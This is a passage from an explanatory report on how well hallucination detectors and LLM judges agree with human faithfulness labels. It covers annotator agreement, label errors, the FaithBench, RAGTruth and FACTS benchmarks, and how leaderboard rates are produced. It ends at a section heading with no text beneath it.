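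All of these values come from a second round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round they worked alone, and alpha was sometimes as low as 0. The instructions encouraged them to keep their own view if they were confident in it, so much of the improvement probably came from people noticing errors they had missed, not just from politeness.

Other experts have also agreed more after discussion. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) relabelled 222 disputed texts themselves, with two experts on each. Their agreement, on a similar scale called Fleiss's kappa, rose from 0.49 before discussion to 0.85 after it. Crowd workers with no special training reached only 0.07 on texts from the same datasets.

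Labels collected in a single pass, without discussion, probably contain many oversights, even if experts wrote them. Agreement between two new experts, each working alone on the same summaries, would probably be well below the alpha of 0.748 measured after discussion.

### The same summary under four sets of rules

Annotators can fully agree on what a summary contains and still leave open whether it counts as an error. In the first release of FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate is 49% if only unwanted errors count, 62% if questionable cases count too, and 84% if benign ones are also included. Counting all three categories instead of only unwanted errors raises GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate less, from 44% to 62%, so no single correction would convert one kind of rate into the other. None of these rates is for ordinary documents, which are easier. The percentages are consistent with about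 61 summaries per model, in which case one summary changes a rate by about 1.6 points.

Later researchers who test detectors on FaithBench also have to decide which labels count as unfaithful. Bao and colleagues used the worst label that any annotator gave, and counted questionable summaries as unfaithful and benign ones as faithful. Tamber and colleagues used the worst label that a majority gave, and left out the benign and questionable summaries. By their count, 396 of the 750 summaries were unwanted, 203 consistent, 84 benign and 67 questionable, so they dropped the fifth of the summaries that people found hardest to classify. Two papers that report a detector's accuracy on FaithBench may therefore have used different summaries and different rules for labeling them.

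Annotation rules differ between datasets. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents. Its guidelines let annotators look up general terms and concepts but not particular people, dates or events. In one of the examples, an answer correctly describes Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer, but the article doesn't give his job. Under the guidelines, annotators mark this "not mentioned", which counts as unfaithful. FaithBench's annotators, by contrast, gave Joe Biden's first name the benefit of the doubt.

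The label for Summary C therefore depends on the guidelines used. It is unfaithful under the strict definition but benign in FaithBench, which counts benign summaries as faithful when scoring detectors. Tamber and colleagues would have left it out. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines it would probably pass as supported, because annotators may look up general knowledge such as what warfarin does.

### Long documents and noisy labels

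Most FaithBench passages are a few hundred words long. The documents in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000, and its developers say their annotators found the work hard because of this length. They trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds, with feedback on systematic mistakes. After this training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time.

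To get better labels than that, Chen and colleagues collected several votes on every sentence. In the first batch, two annotators labelled each sentence, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. The developers then used a statistical model to estimate how reliable each annotator was, removed the worst, and had three people label each item in the remaining two thirds of the data. Where three people had voted independently, kappa was 0.46, close to the figure for the two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study before they talked. In the finished dataset, 35% of answers are unfaithful. The developers had looked for answers that shared few words with the reference answer, so this isn't a natural rate either.

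They also replaced the final labels with worse ones to test how bad labels affect a detector's measured performance. The table gives the results for an LLM judge with three worked examples in its prompt. F1 is for the unfaithful class.

| Labels in the test | Measured F1 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 0.69 | 74% |
| 15% replaced, from annotators who often dissented | 0.68 | 72% |
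| 15% replaced, from scattered dissenting votes | 0.64 | 68% |
| 15% flipped at random | 0.61 | 66% |
| All labels from an LLM judge | 0.93 | 93% |

Random errors in the human labels make a detector look worse than it is. Annotators' real errors distorted the results less. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because people err on borderline cases, where the detector is often wrong too, so some of the errors cancel out.

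The labels in the last row are worrying because an LLM judge wrote them using nearly the same prompt as the detector, and only about 75% of them matched the final human labels. The detector looked almost perfect when measured against them because the test compared two similar judges. Anyone who replaces human labels with an LLM's to save money risks the same result.

Noisy training labels mattered less in these experiments. They lowered a fine-tuned detector's F1 from 0.66 with clean labels to between 0.63 and 0.64.

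Every detector in the study did worse on documents of more than 5,000 characters. The fine-tuned detector's score fell from 0.73 on the shortest documents to 0.50 on the longest, and the plain LLM judge's score fell from 0.71 to 0.62. Some of that drop may come from less reliable labels, since long documents are hard for people too.

### Errors that language models found in human labels

Rechecking every old label would take as much work as the original annotation, so several teams have run LLMs over existing datasets and had people review only the labels that differed from the LLMs' output.

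Nahum and colleagues checked the human labels in four datasets, including the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled in 2020. Their ensemble of four LLMs disagreed with 39% of the labels in a sample of 160 summaries from that set. Two experts then judged the disputed cases without seeing either verdict, and concluded that 17% of the sample had the wrong label. They therefore sided with the LLMs in about 43% of the disputes and with the original annotators in the rest. Across the four datasets, the share of wrong labels ranged from 6% to 21%. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident, the human label was wrong in more than two thirds of the disputes.

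*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger mix of 1,749 claims from 14 datasets. Its reviewers examined 344 disputed cases and judged that the label was wrong in 117, the LLM was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. For example, if an article calls a football club "United" and a claim calls it "the Red Devils", the verdict depends on whether the annotator knows the nickname. The reviewers' first-pass agreement was 52%. After they corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous cases, the largest MiniCheck model dropped from second to fifth among nine detectors.

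Annotators sometimes mark faithful text as an error, but missed errors seem to be the bigger problem. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined news summaries in which earlier annotators had explained each error they found. They prompted an LLM to suggest as many further errors as it could and rejected the bad suggestions by hand. This raised the number of known errors by 31%. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had labelled faithful, 128 contained at least one error.

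RAGTruth is a set of nearly 18,000 responses that researchers often use to train and test detectors. Two people labelled each response, and according to Greyling they agreed on 91.8% of them. If about 29% of responses are unfaithful, as in the question-answering part of the data, that is an alpha of roughly 0.80, which is better than FaithBench's. Yet when another team relabelled 408 of the responses, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that result in *RT4CHART* and also relabelled 2,675 responses themselves. An LLM disputed the labels of 1,546 of these, and after two of the researchers reviewed the disputed labels, the number of unfaithful responses was 1.68 times the original count.

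Some of this increase may reflect stricter rules or finer marking rather than oversights, and Yu and colleagues later tested their own detector on the new labels. Still, the original annotators could agree closely while missing many errors, because two people who overlook the same error count as agreeing. Alpha measures whether labels are repeatable, so it can be high even when they are wrong.

LLMs are not reliable enough to replace human annotators. *LEMON* (2026), a study of a different kind of detector, used a 32-billion-parameter model to label new responses in the RAGTruth format. When the researchers checked a sample, most of the model's mistakes were false alarms, and clear misses were rare. An LLM with that tendency is useful for flagging possibly unfaithful responses, provided that a person reviews them.

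### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

A detector can be more accurate than the people who labelled its test set, but their errors limit its score. Take a test set in which 17% of the labels are wrong, as in the sample of BBC summaries. A perfect detector would score 83% on it. A detector that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', would score 76%. One that copied the annotators' every mistake would score 100%, though it would be right only 83% of the time. Above a certain point, then, a higher score may just mean that the detector has learned the annotators' habits.

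Nahum and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% when measured against corrected labels, while a small classifier they had fine-tuned on the original labels fell from second to eighth among nine models.

That comparison favours the LLMs, however, because the experts reviewed only the labels that LLMs had disputed. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the LLMs' verdict, and any error that both the annotators and the LLMs missed stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues partly dealt with this by not ranking the four models that had flagged the labels. Yu and colleagues checked 70 undisputed labels and found over 98% of them correct, which suggests that annotators and LLMs rarely miss the same errors, though this check could catch only errors that the reviewers recognised.

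When annotators disagree only because someone overlooked something, their agreement rate doesn't limit how accurate a detector can be. A good LLM judge may already be about as accurate as one trained annotator working alone. On TRIVIA+, the plain judge was right 75% of the time, compared with about 77% for a single annotator in training. Ambiguous cases do limit accuracy, because if competent people still disagree after discussing whether "almost three hours" fairly describes 2 hours 45 minutes, there is no correct answer for a detector to find. Those cases need a rule, which has to be the same for every model whose rate is compared.

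### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Most tests of detectors label each summary as either faithful or unfaithful, so a summary with one error counts the same as a summary with six. In the data from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, unfaithful summaries had about two errors each on average, but binary labels don't show how those errors are distributed across summaries.

It also hides how much harm an error could do. "Unwanted" is FaithBench's most serious class, but one summary in that class only implies that an actress finished her role in *Twin Peaks* in 2017, when the passage gives 2016. The reversed warfarin instruction in Summary B would get the same label. RAGTruth's annotators graded their spans as "evident" or "subtle", but these grades are closer to how obvious an error is than to how dangerous it is. A subtle change to a dose could be the worst error in a summary. Users of the data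 often discard these grades. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, counts a response as hallucinated if it has a marked span of any type, and acknowledges that this loses information about severity.

The labels don't record omissions, because annotators mark spans of the summary and a missing sentence has no span to mark. A fourth summary of the hospital note might read, "The patient will have a hip operation on 14 May." The note supports every word, so any annotator following the rules would mark the summary consistent. But a nurse who relied on it would not know that the patient has to stop taking warfarin, which could lead to the same bleeding that Summary B might cause.

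Detectors do sometimes react to missing information, but not in a usable way. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that LLMs tended to report omitted details as inconsistencies, even when instructed to check only what the summary contained. If a judge rejected the fourth summary because it omitted the warfarin, a test against faithfulness labels would record a false alarm, although a clinician might well want the warning.

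MedFactEval, the medical evaluation that uses a jury of LLMs, does check for omissions. Clinicians first list the key facts that a summary of a case must contain, and the jury checks whether each one is there. This catches the missing warfarin, and the list reflects clinicians' judgment of what matters, but they have to write a new one for every case.

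## How well detectors agree with human annotators

Detectors agree with human annotators far better on some test sets than on others. In tests published in 2025, the best LLM judges reached balanced accuracy of about 80 to 85% on ordinary summaries, but less than 70% on summaries that researchers picked because detectors disagreed about them.

### Four test sets compared

Tamber and colleagues tested seven trained classifiers and six LLMs on human-labelled summaries from four datasets. AggreFact has news summaries by fine-tuned models that predate ChatGPT. RAGTruth has summaries by six LLMs, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. TofuEval has meeting summaries by early chat models such as GPT-3.5. FaithBench has summaries of passages chosen for their difficulty, written by ten mostly newer LLMs.

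Each LLM judged the summaries with three prompts. One came from RAGAS and listed claims to verify, one was the strict JSON prompt from FACTS Grounding, and one had the judge reason step by step about the whole summary before answering. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for some detectors. An asterisk marks detectors used in choosing FaithBench's passages.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
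|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024), step-by-step prompt | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5* | 77.4 |
| o3-mini (2025), step-by-step prompt | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| o3-mini (2025), JSON prompt | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (2024), step-by-step prompt | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 58.3 | 75.3 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6* | 65.8 |
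| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7* | 67.1 |
| AlignScore, larger version, whole summary | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |

GPT-4o had the best average, 77%. It scored 82% on the first three datasets and 62.5% on FaithBench, so the average isn't a good estimate for either kind of summary.

Small classifiers are competitive on some of these sets. The largest MiniCheck model came within three points of the best judge on AggreFact, and on TofuEval it beat o3-mini under all three prompts. Outside FaithBench, it trailed most on RAGTruth, where GPT-4o led by almost six points. HHEM-2.1-Open, which has only 110 million parameters, did respectably on AggreFact but scored only 64% on RAGTruth's summaries, even though its training data included other RAGTruth examples.

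A good score on older summaries does not reliably predict good performance on newer ones. The first open version of HHEM scored 79% on AggreFact, almost the same as GPT-4o, but 53%, close to chance, on the LLM-written summaries in RAGTruth.

Changing the prompt also moved GPT-4o's average by four points and that of Llama-3.1 8B, a much smaller model, by nearly ten. No prompt was best in every case. For o3-mini, the JSON prompt was over five points better than the step-by-step prompt on FaithBench but over six points worse on TofuEval.

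### Why every detector does badly on FaithBench

Bao and colleagues chose passages for FaithBench because five detectors disagreed about their summaries. When detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them is wrong, so choosing passages this way guarantees that the test set includes detector errors.

Suppose five detectors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All five will agree on 33% of summaries. On the other 67%, each detector is right only 70% of the time, even though its overall accuracy is still 80%. A sixth detector whose mistakes were also independent would still score 80% on those summaries, because its output wasn't used to select them. In practice its accuracy would drop somewhat too, because detectors tend to make mistakes on the same summaries.

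The five detectors used to select the passages were HHEM-2.1-Open, two other trained classifiers, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 with the step-by-step prompt. Tamber and colleagues warn that this role may lower their scores on FaithBench, but the results show little sign of it. AlignScore, which wasn't used in the selection, did slightly worse than HHEM when both scored whole summaries. GPT-4o scored three points lower with the selection prompt than with the JSON prompt, but the difference was even larger for o3-mini, which didn't exist when the passages were chosen. Most of the drop on FaithBench therefore seems to come from summaries that are hard for all detectors.

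FaithBench shows whether detectors tend to miss unfaithful summaries or wrongly flag faithful ones in difficult cases, but not how often they err on typical summaries. For most detectors, the comparison gives only balanced accuracy and macro-F1. Since the test had 396 unfaithful and 203 faithful summaries, these two scores are enough to estimate how many of each a detector classified correctly.

| Detector on FaithBench | Unfaithful summaries flagged | Faithful summaries passed |
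|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | about 8% | about 98% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 29% | 97% |
| o3-mini, JSON prompt | 44% | 94% |

Nearly all the judges' mistakes were unfaithful summaries that they passed. Even o3-mini, which had the best balanced accuracy, passed 222 of the 396. AlignScore flagged only about 1% of them, so it was almost the same as a detector that passes everything. HHEM flagged far more summaries when it checked each claim separately, presumably because a summary with ten claims has ten chances to fail, but it also rejected a quarter of the faithful ones.

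Based on the number of summaries alone, the margin of error on a balanced accuracy is three or four points either way. The real margin is probably somewhat wider, because ten summaries share each passage and a confusing passage can affect them all. o3-mini's two-point lead over HHEM may therefore be due to chance.

### How Google DeepMind tested the FACTS judges

FACTS Grounding covers summaries, answers to questions and rewritten documents, which must all be based only on a document the user supplies. Google DeepMind tested the benchmark's judges on a private set of human-labelled responses before launching the leaderboard in December 2024, and again on a new set for the second version a year later.

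Jacovi and colleagues report 402 responses in the first set, but their percentages fit 406, of which 62 were unfaithful. The table shows the three judges they chose, each with the prompt that gave it the highest macro-F1.

| Judge, first version | Unfaithful responses caught (of 62) | Faithful responses passed (of 344) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 285 | 81% | 75% |
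| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34 | 305 | 83% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27 | 326 | 87% | 69% |
| Passing everything | 0 | 344 | 85% | 50% |

The chosen judges passed between 32% and 56% of the unfaithful responses. Passing every response would have been more accurate than using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because so few of the responses were unfaithful. These figures probably overstate how well the judges perform, because Jacovi and colleagues picked the best of seven prompts on the same responses they used to report accuracy, and the best prompt may have scored well partly by chance.

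Because the leaderboard averages the judges' pass rates, the other two can't overrule a judge that wrongly passes a response.

For the second version, *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives accuracy, precision and recall for each candidate judge on 320 responses, with "faithful" as the positive class. The underlying counts can be rebuilt from those. Let N be the number of responses, G the number that are faithful, a the accuracy, p the precision and r the recall. A judge wrongly rejects G(1 − r) faithful responses. It correctly passes rG, and since a share p of everything it passes is faithful, it wrongly passes rG/p − rG. Adding the two kinds of mistake and setting the sum equal to N(1 − a) gives

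G = N(1 − a) ÷ (1 − 2r + r/p)

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 320 responses with an accuracy of 75.94%, so it made 77 mistakes. Its precision of 85.71% and recall of 83.33% imply 0.3056 mistakes per faithful response, so 252 responses were faithful and 68 were unfaithful. The judge passed 210 of the faithful responses. These made up 85.71% of the 245 responses it passed, so it also passed 35 unfaithful ones and caught the other 33. The same steps give whole numbers for the other judges.

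Google DeepMind chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, both from 2025, with a slightly modified prompt. The ranges in the table are 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| Judge, second version | Unfaithful responses caught (of 68) | Faithful responses passed (of 252) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33, or 49% (37–60%) | 210, or 83% (78–87%) | 76% | 66% | 65.3% |
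| GPT-5, new prompt | 46, or 68% (56–78%) | 183, or 73% (67–78%) | 72% | 70% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 19, or 28% (19–40%) | 234, or 93% (89–95%) | 79% | 60% | 61.8% |
| Passing everything | 0 | 252 | 79% | 50% | 44.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the unfaithful responses. GPT-5 missed a third, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the faithful ones. Fewer than half of the responses it flagged were unfaithful according to the human labels. The two models have almost the same macro-F1 despite making different mistakes.

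The intervals are wide because the test includes only 68 unfaithful responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash's true sensitivity on responses like these could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 60%. The test also gives little reason to prefer the winners to the runners-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on macro-F1, but if it had missed one more unfaithful response, it would have come third, behind GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

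GPT-5's judgments depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The new prompt more than doubled the number of unfaithful responses it caught, from 19 to 46, but almost quadrupled the number of faithful ones it rejected, from 18 to 69. A developer who chose by accuracy would have kept the old prompt. Either choice can be defended, but the same model would get very different scores under the two prompts.

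The new judges are better than the old ones at catching errors when both are tested on the same responses, so the two sets of tests don't show that judges got worse between 2024 and 2025. Google DeepMind also ran the three old judges on the new responses, using the old prompt. Of the 68 unfaithful responses, GPT-4o caught 20, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 10. On the first set, they had caught 42, 34 and 27 of 62. The prompts may not match exactly in every case, but the drop is so large that the second set must contain errors that are much harder to find.

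### Summaries that surface features get wrong

A detector can also score well on a test set without checking whether the source supports each claim. If the unfaithful summaries in the set tend to share fewer words with their sources, the detector can score well by measuring word overlap.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested for this by training a deliberately shallow classifier that never compares the meaning of individual claims. Its six inputs are the number of word pairs a summary shares with its source, the share of the summary's names that appear in the source, the average similarity of its sentences to source sentences, the proportions of new words and new sentences, and how much shorter it is than the source. They trained the classifier on one group of human-labelled datasets and ran it on others. They labelled a summary "easy" if the prediction was confident and right, "hard" if it was confident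 and wrong, and "medium" if it was among the least confident fifth, right or wrong.

In the hospital example, Summary B would probably be hard for a detector to classify, because it reuses the note's words and only the order of events is wrong. The faithful paraphrase "From 9 May she must pause her warfarin ahead of surgery" would probably also be hard, because it uses few of the note's words.

They then evaluated six detectors on each group by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. All six did best on the easy summaries and clearly worse on the hard ones. The older designs, QuestEval and SummaC, already dropped sharply on the medium group. The trained classifiers and the one LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, did better there but also did poorly on the hard summaries.

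This suggests that detectors get some of their accuracy from surface features. But wrong human labels may account for part of the drop. When an annotator mislabels a summary, a correct prediction by the shallow classifier counts as a mistake. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and the classifier judges about 75% of summaries correctly, regardless of whether the label is right. Then the label is wrong for a quarter of the classifier's apparent mistakes and about 4% of its apparent successes. A detector could do well on that quarter only by making the same errors as the annotators. A 10% error rate is realistic, given what other researchers found when they rechecked such datasets.

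Errors written on purpose are even easier to detect. For HaluEval, a popular test set, GPT-3.5 was told to write wrong answers to questions about short documents. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to detect these answers, and it reached an F1 of 0.996 for the unfaithful class. The same method reached only 0.67 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where models made the errors unprompted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge without any training, fell from 0.83 on HaluEval to 0.62 on RAGTruth and 0.69 on TRIVIA+. Part of the drop occurs because half of HaluEval's answers are wrong and F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer, but this can't explain a fall from 0.996 to about two thirds. Chen and colleagues also plotted the answers by content and found that HaluEval's invented errors were separate from its correct answers, while natural errors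 were mixed in with correct ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, had a middling F1 on RAGTruth. It caught 86% of the answers labelled unfaithful, but more than half of the answers it flagged were labelled faithful. If the labels were right, a hospital that had staff check every flag from such a judge would spend most of that time on faithful summaries.

### Giving the judge labelled examples

The biggest improvement on FaithBench came from FaithJudge, a method by Tamber and colleagues. The judge's prompt contains human-labelled summaries of a passage, with every unsupported span that annotators marked, its label and the related part of the source. The judge then decides whether a new summary of the same passage is faithful.

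To test it, they took each FaithBench summary in turn and put the other nine summaries of its passage in the prompt.

| Judge on FaithBench | Best balanced accuracy without examples | With FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |

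FaithJudge with o3-mini flagged 322 of the 396 unfaithful summaries and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones. Without examples in the prompt, o3-mini flagged 174 of the unfaithful summaries. Adding more examples raised sensitivity but slightly lowered specificity. The examples didn't improve Llama-3.1 8B's performance, but they improved the slightly smaller Qwen-2.5 7B's by 14 points, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model benefits from them. Majority votes among three or four of the models did no better than o3-mini alone.

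Showing the judge annotated summaries of the same passage probably works for two reasons. First, ten summaries of one passage often go wrong in the same place. If the passage says that penguins cannot fly and an annotator has marked "no birds can fly" as an error in one summary, the judge only needs to recognise a similar sentence in another. Second, the examples show the annotators' habits, such as how much background knowledge they let a summary add. This brings the judge's verdicts closer to those of the annotators, which is an improvement only for someone who wants to apply the same standard.

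The judge didn't fully learn the standard, though. The main test left out benign and questionable summaries. The judge flagged 34 of the 84 benign ones and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a third option, it chose that label for only 10 of the 84 benign summaries, so they use it only for yes-or-no verdicts.

FaithJudge works only on documents for which people have already labelled several summaries. This suits a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same passages and one round of annotation can be reused for many models. A hospital can't use it to check the summary of a new patient's record, because nobody has labelled other summaries of that record, and anyone with time to label them could check the new summary directly. The method also needs examples of errors. When Tamber and colleagues extended it to RAGTruth, they removed every source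 whose responses had no labelled errors.

Its accuracy on newer models is also uncertain. In the FaithBench test, the examples and the summaries being tested came from the same ten models. A later model may make different mistakes, which would make the examples less useful. Checking this would require new human labels for the later model's summaries.

### Judges released in 2026

The strongest recent test, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), ran OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Sol on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, one of the same datasets. The responses were summaries, answers to questions and short texts written from structured data. The paper compared GPT-6 Sol with "decision models", a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each of several fixed verdicts instead of writing text.

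| Judge | Unfaithful responses flagged (of 943) | Faithful responses passed (of 1,732) | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 71% | 82.7% | $10.97 |
| Perplexity's decision model | 69% | 97% | 82.7% | $0.09 |
| Jev, from TypeSafe AI | 79% | 86% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Luna, as a decision model | 98% | 30% | 64.0% | $0.44 |

The top three are tied on balanced accuracy but make very different mistakes. GPT-6 Sol rarely misses an unfaithful response and wrongly flags 29% of the faithful ones. Perplexity's model wrongly flags only 3%, but it misses nearly a third of the unfaithful responses, most of them responses with a single error. It caught 57% of those and 96% of responses with three errors or more. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of the responses with one error. (GPT-4o's 85% on RAGTruth in the earlier comparison was for summaries only, so it doesn't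 mean that GPT-4o is the better judge.)

The tie between GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's model depends on the original RAGTruth labels, which miss many errors. If these are the 2,675 responses that Yu and colleagues relabelled, the new labels mark about 1,580 of them as unfaithful, up from 943. That means at least about 640 of the 1,732 responses originally labelled faithful contain an error. GPT-6 Sol flagged about 500 of those 1,732, so many of its false alarms may be real errors that the first annotators missed. Perplexity's model flagged only about 700 responses in total, so it could have caught at most about 44% of the 1,580. It would be unlikely to tie with GPT-6 Sol under the new labels, though these may be stricter.

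Rechecking other datasets has also raised the measured accuracy of judges. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed cases from two datasets of news summaries where a GPT or Gemini model had disagreed with the dataset's label. They decided that the summary was unfaithful in 83% of these cases from one dataset and 73% from the other. With the corrected labels, the two models' accuracy rose by two to nine points, to between 90% and 96%. The corrections could hardly have lowered these scores, because people again reviewed only labels that differed from a model's answer.

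The way test cases are sampled can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares judges with human verdicts on claims made by an AI search tool. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 95% of 101 claims and missed none of the 46 unsupported ones. But the researchers had used Gemini's own verdicts to balance the sample, so half were claims it had rejected and only about 50 were claims it had passed. Finding no errors among 50 claims is still compatible with an error rate of up to 6%, which could mean many missed errors if Gemini passes most claims in ordinary use. Agreement also varied between annotators. GPT-5.2 agreed with the first annotator on 94% of claims but with another, who labelled a different sample, on only 82%, mainly because it flagged borderline claims that the second annotator accepted.

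Tuning a judge's prompt brings a further risk. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn short lists of facts into sentences in four languages, and people rated the faithfulness of 540 of these outputs from 1 to 5. The researchers tuned their judge prompt on these examples with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, then tried the final prompt with other judges and on 108 new examples. They measured agreement by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones.

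| Judge | 540 examples used for tuning | 108 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 |

DeepSeek, the judge used for tuning, did far worse on the 108 new examples, while the other judges barely changed. Kochelka and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the prompt to DeepSeek's behaviour on the first examples. They had also used DeepSeek's early scores to choose a balanced mix of examples, which may have put it at a disadvantage similar to HHEM's on FaithBench. They would not have noticed the drop without the new examples. Google DeepMind's published figures for the FACTS judges lack such a check, because it used the same responses to choose the prompts and to measure the judges.

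*Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B disagreed with manual labels on 10 to 14% of individual sentences, depending on the dataset, and the older Llama-3.1 8B on up to 29%. The sample was 492 sentences from 100 summaries, about five per summary. If a judge mislabels one sentence in ten and its errors are independent, it will mislabel at least one sentence in 41% of five-sentence summaries. Not all of those errors would change the verdict on the whole summary, but a judge that is 90% accurate on sentences can be considerably less accurate on summaries.

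Recent judges can also differ widely on how many summaries in the same set contain hallucinations. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 1,000 summaries that a small model had written for BanSum, a Bengali dataset. GPT-5.2 reported no hallucinations, while Claude reported them in 25.5% of the summaries. Five annotators then reviewed 100 cases where the judges agreed and 100 where they differed, without knowing which judge had given which verdict. Where the judges agreed, the annotators confirmed the verdict in 93% of cases. Where they differed, the annotators accepted Claude's verdict in 84% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 38%, so they must have accepted both in some cases. GPT-5.2 had passed summaries with small factual errors. In the search study, the same model had been stricter than one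 of the human annotators, so a judge that is strict on one task can be lenient on another.

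## From verdicts to published rates and rankings

Leaderboards turn thousands of verdicts from these detectors into one percentage per model. Operators commonly publish that percentage without correcting for the detector's mistakes, although the effect of those mistakes is fairly easy to calculate.

### How two leaderboards produce their numbers

Vectara asks each model to summarise every article in a private set. HHEM scores the summaries, and the published hallucination rate is the share that score below 0.5.

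Vectara replaced the leaderboard's articles in late 2025. Its August 2025 page lists 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Tamber and colleagues give their median length as about 217 words. The new set has 7,731 articles from ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara rates about half as high complexity, such as a page from an electronic device's reference manual. It also rewrote the prompt to forbid inference and outside knowledge and to limit a summary to a fifth of the article's length.

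The table compares some models' rates on the two sets. Vectara's launch announcement gives exact figures for only some of them.

| Model | Old set, August 2025 | New set, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high reasoning effort, 4.9% at minimal | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for the May 2025 version) | over 10% |
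| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 13.6% |

On the old set, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had nearly the same hallucination rate. On the new one, gpt-oss-120b's rate is at least three times as high as Flash-Lite's. Someone choosing between them in August 2025 had no sign of this difference. Vectara attributes the higher rates on the new set to harder articles, and it did find more hallucinations in longer and more complex ones. But the prompt and the version of HHEM changed at the same time, so we cannot tell from the two columns how much each of the three changes contributed.

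Vectara also treats refusals differently now. Some models declined to summarise some of the old documents, so Vectara calculated every rate on the 831 that all the models had summarised. On the new set, it calculates each model's rate on the articles that model summarised, so two models' rates may cover different articles. Vectara publishes an answer rate beside each hallucination rate, and its chart of the best models leaves out any that answered less than 95% of the time. A model could skip 387 articles and still be eligible for the chart. If it would have summarised half of those unfaithfully, a published rate of 10% would have been 12% on the full set.

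FACTS Grounding publishes the share of responses that pass, so higher scores are better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge all 1,719 responses from a model, and the score is the average of their two pass rates. Before the score is calculated, a filter fails any response that evades the request. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reported in December 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 15 models, at 74.2%, and o4-mini scored lowest, at 29.3%. Most scores have a margin of error of about two points either way. Randomly sampling 1,719 responses would produce a margin of that size even with perfect judges, so the margin doesn't seem to account for the judges' mistakes.

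### What the detector's errors do to a rate

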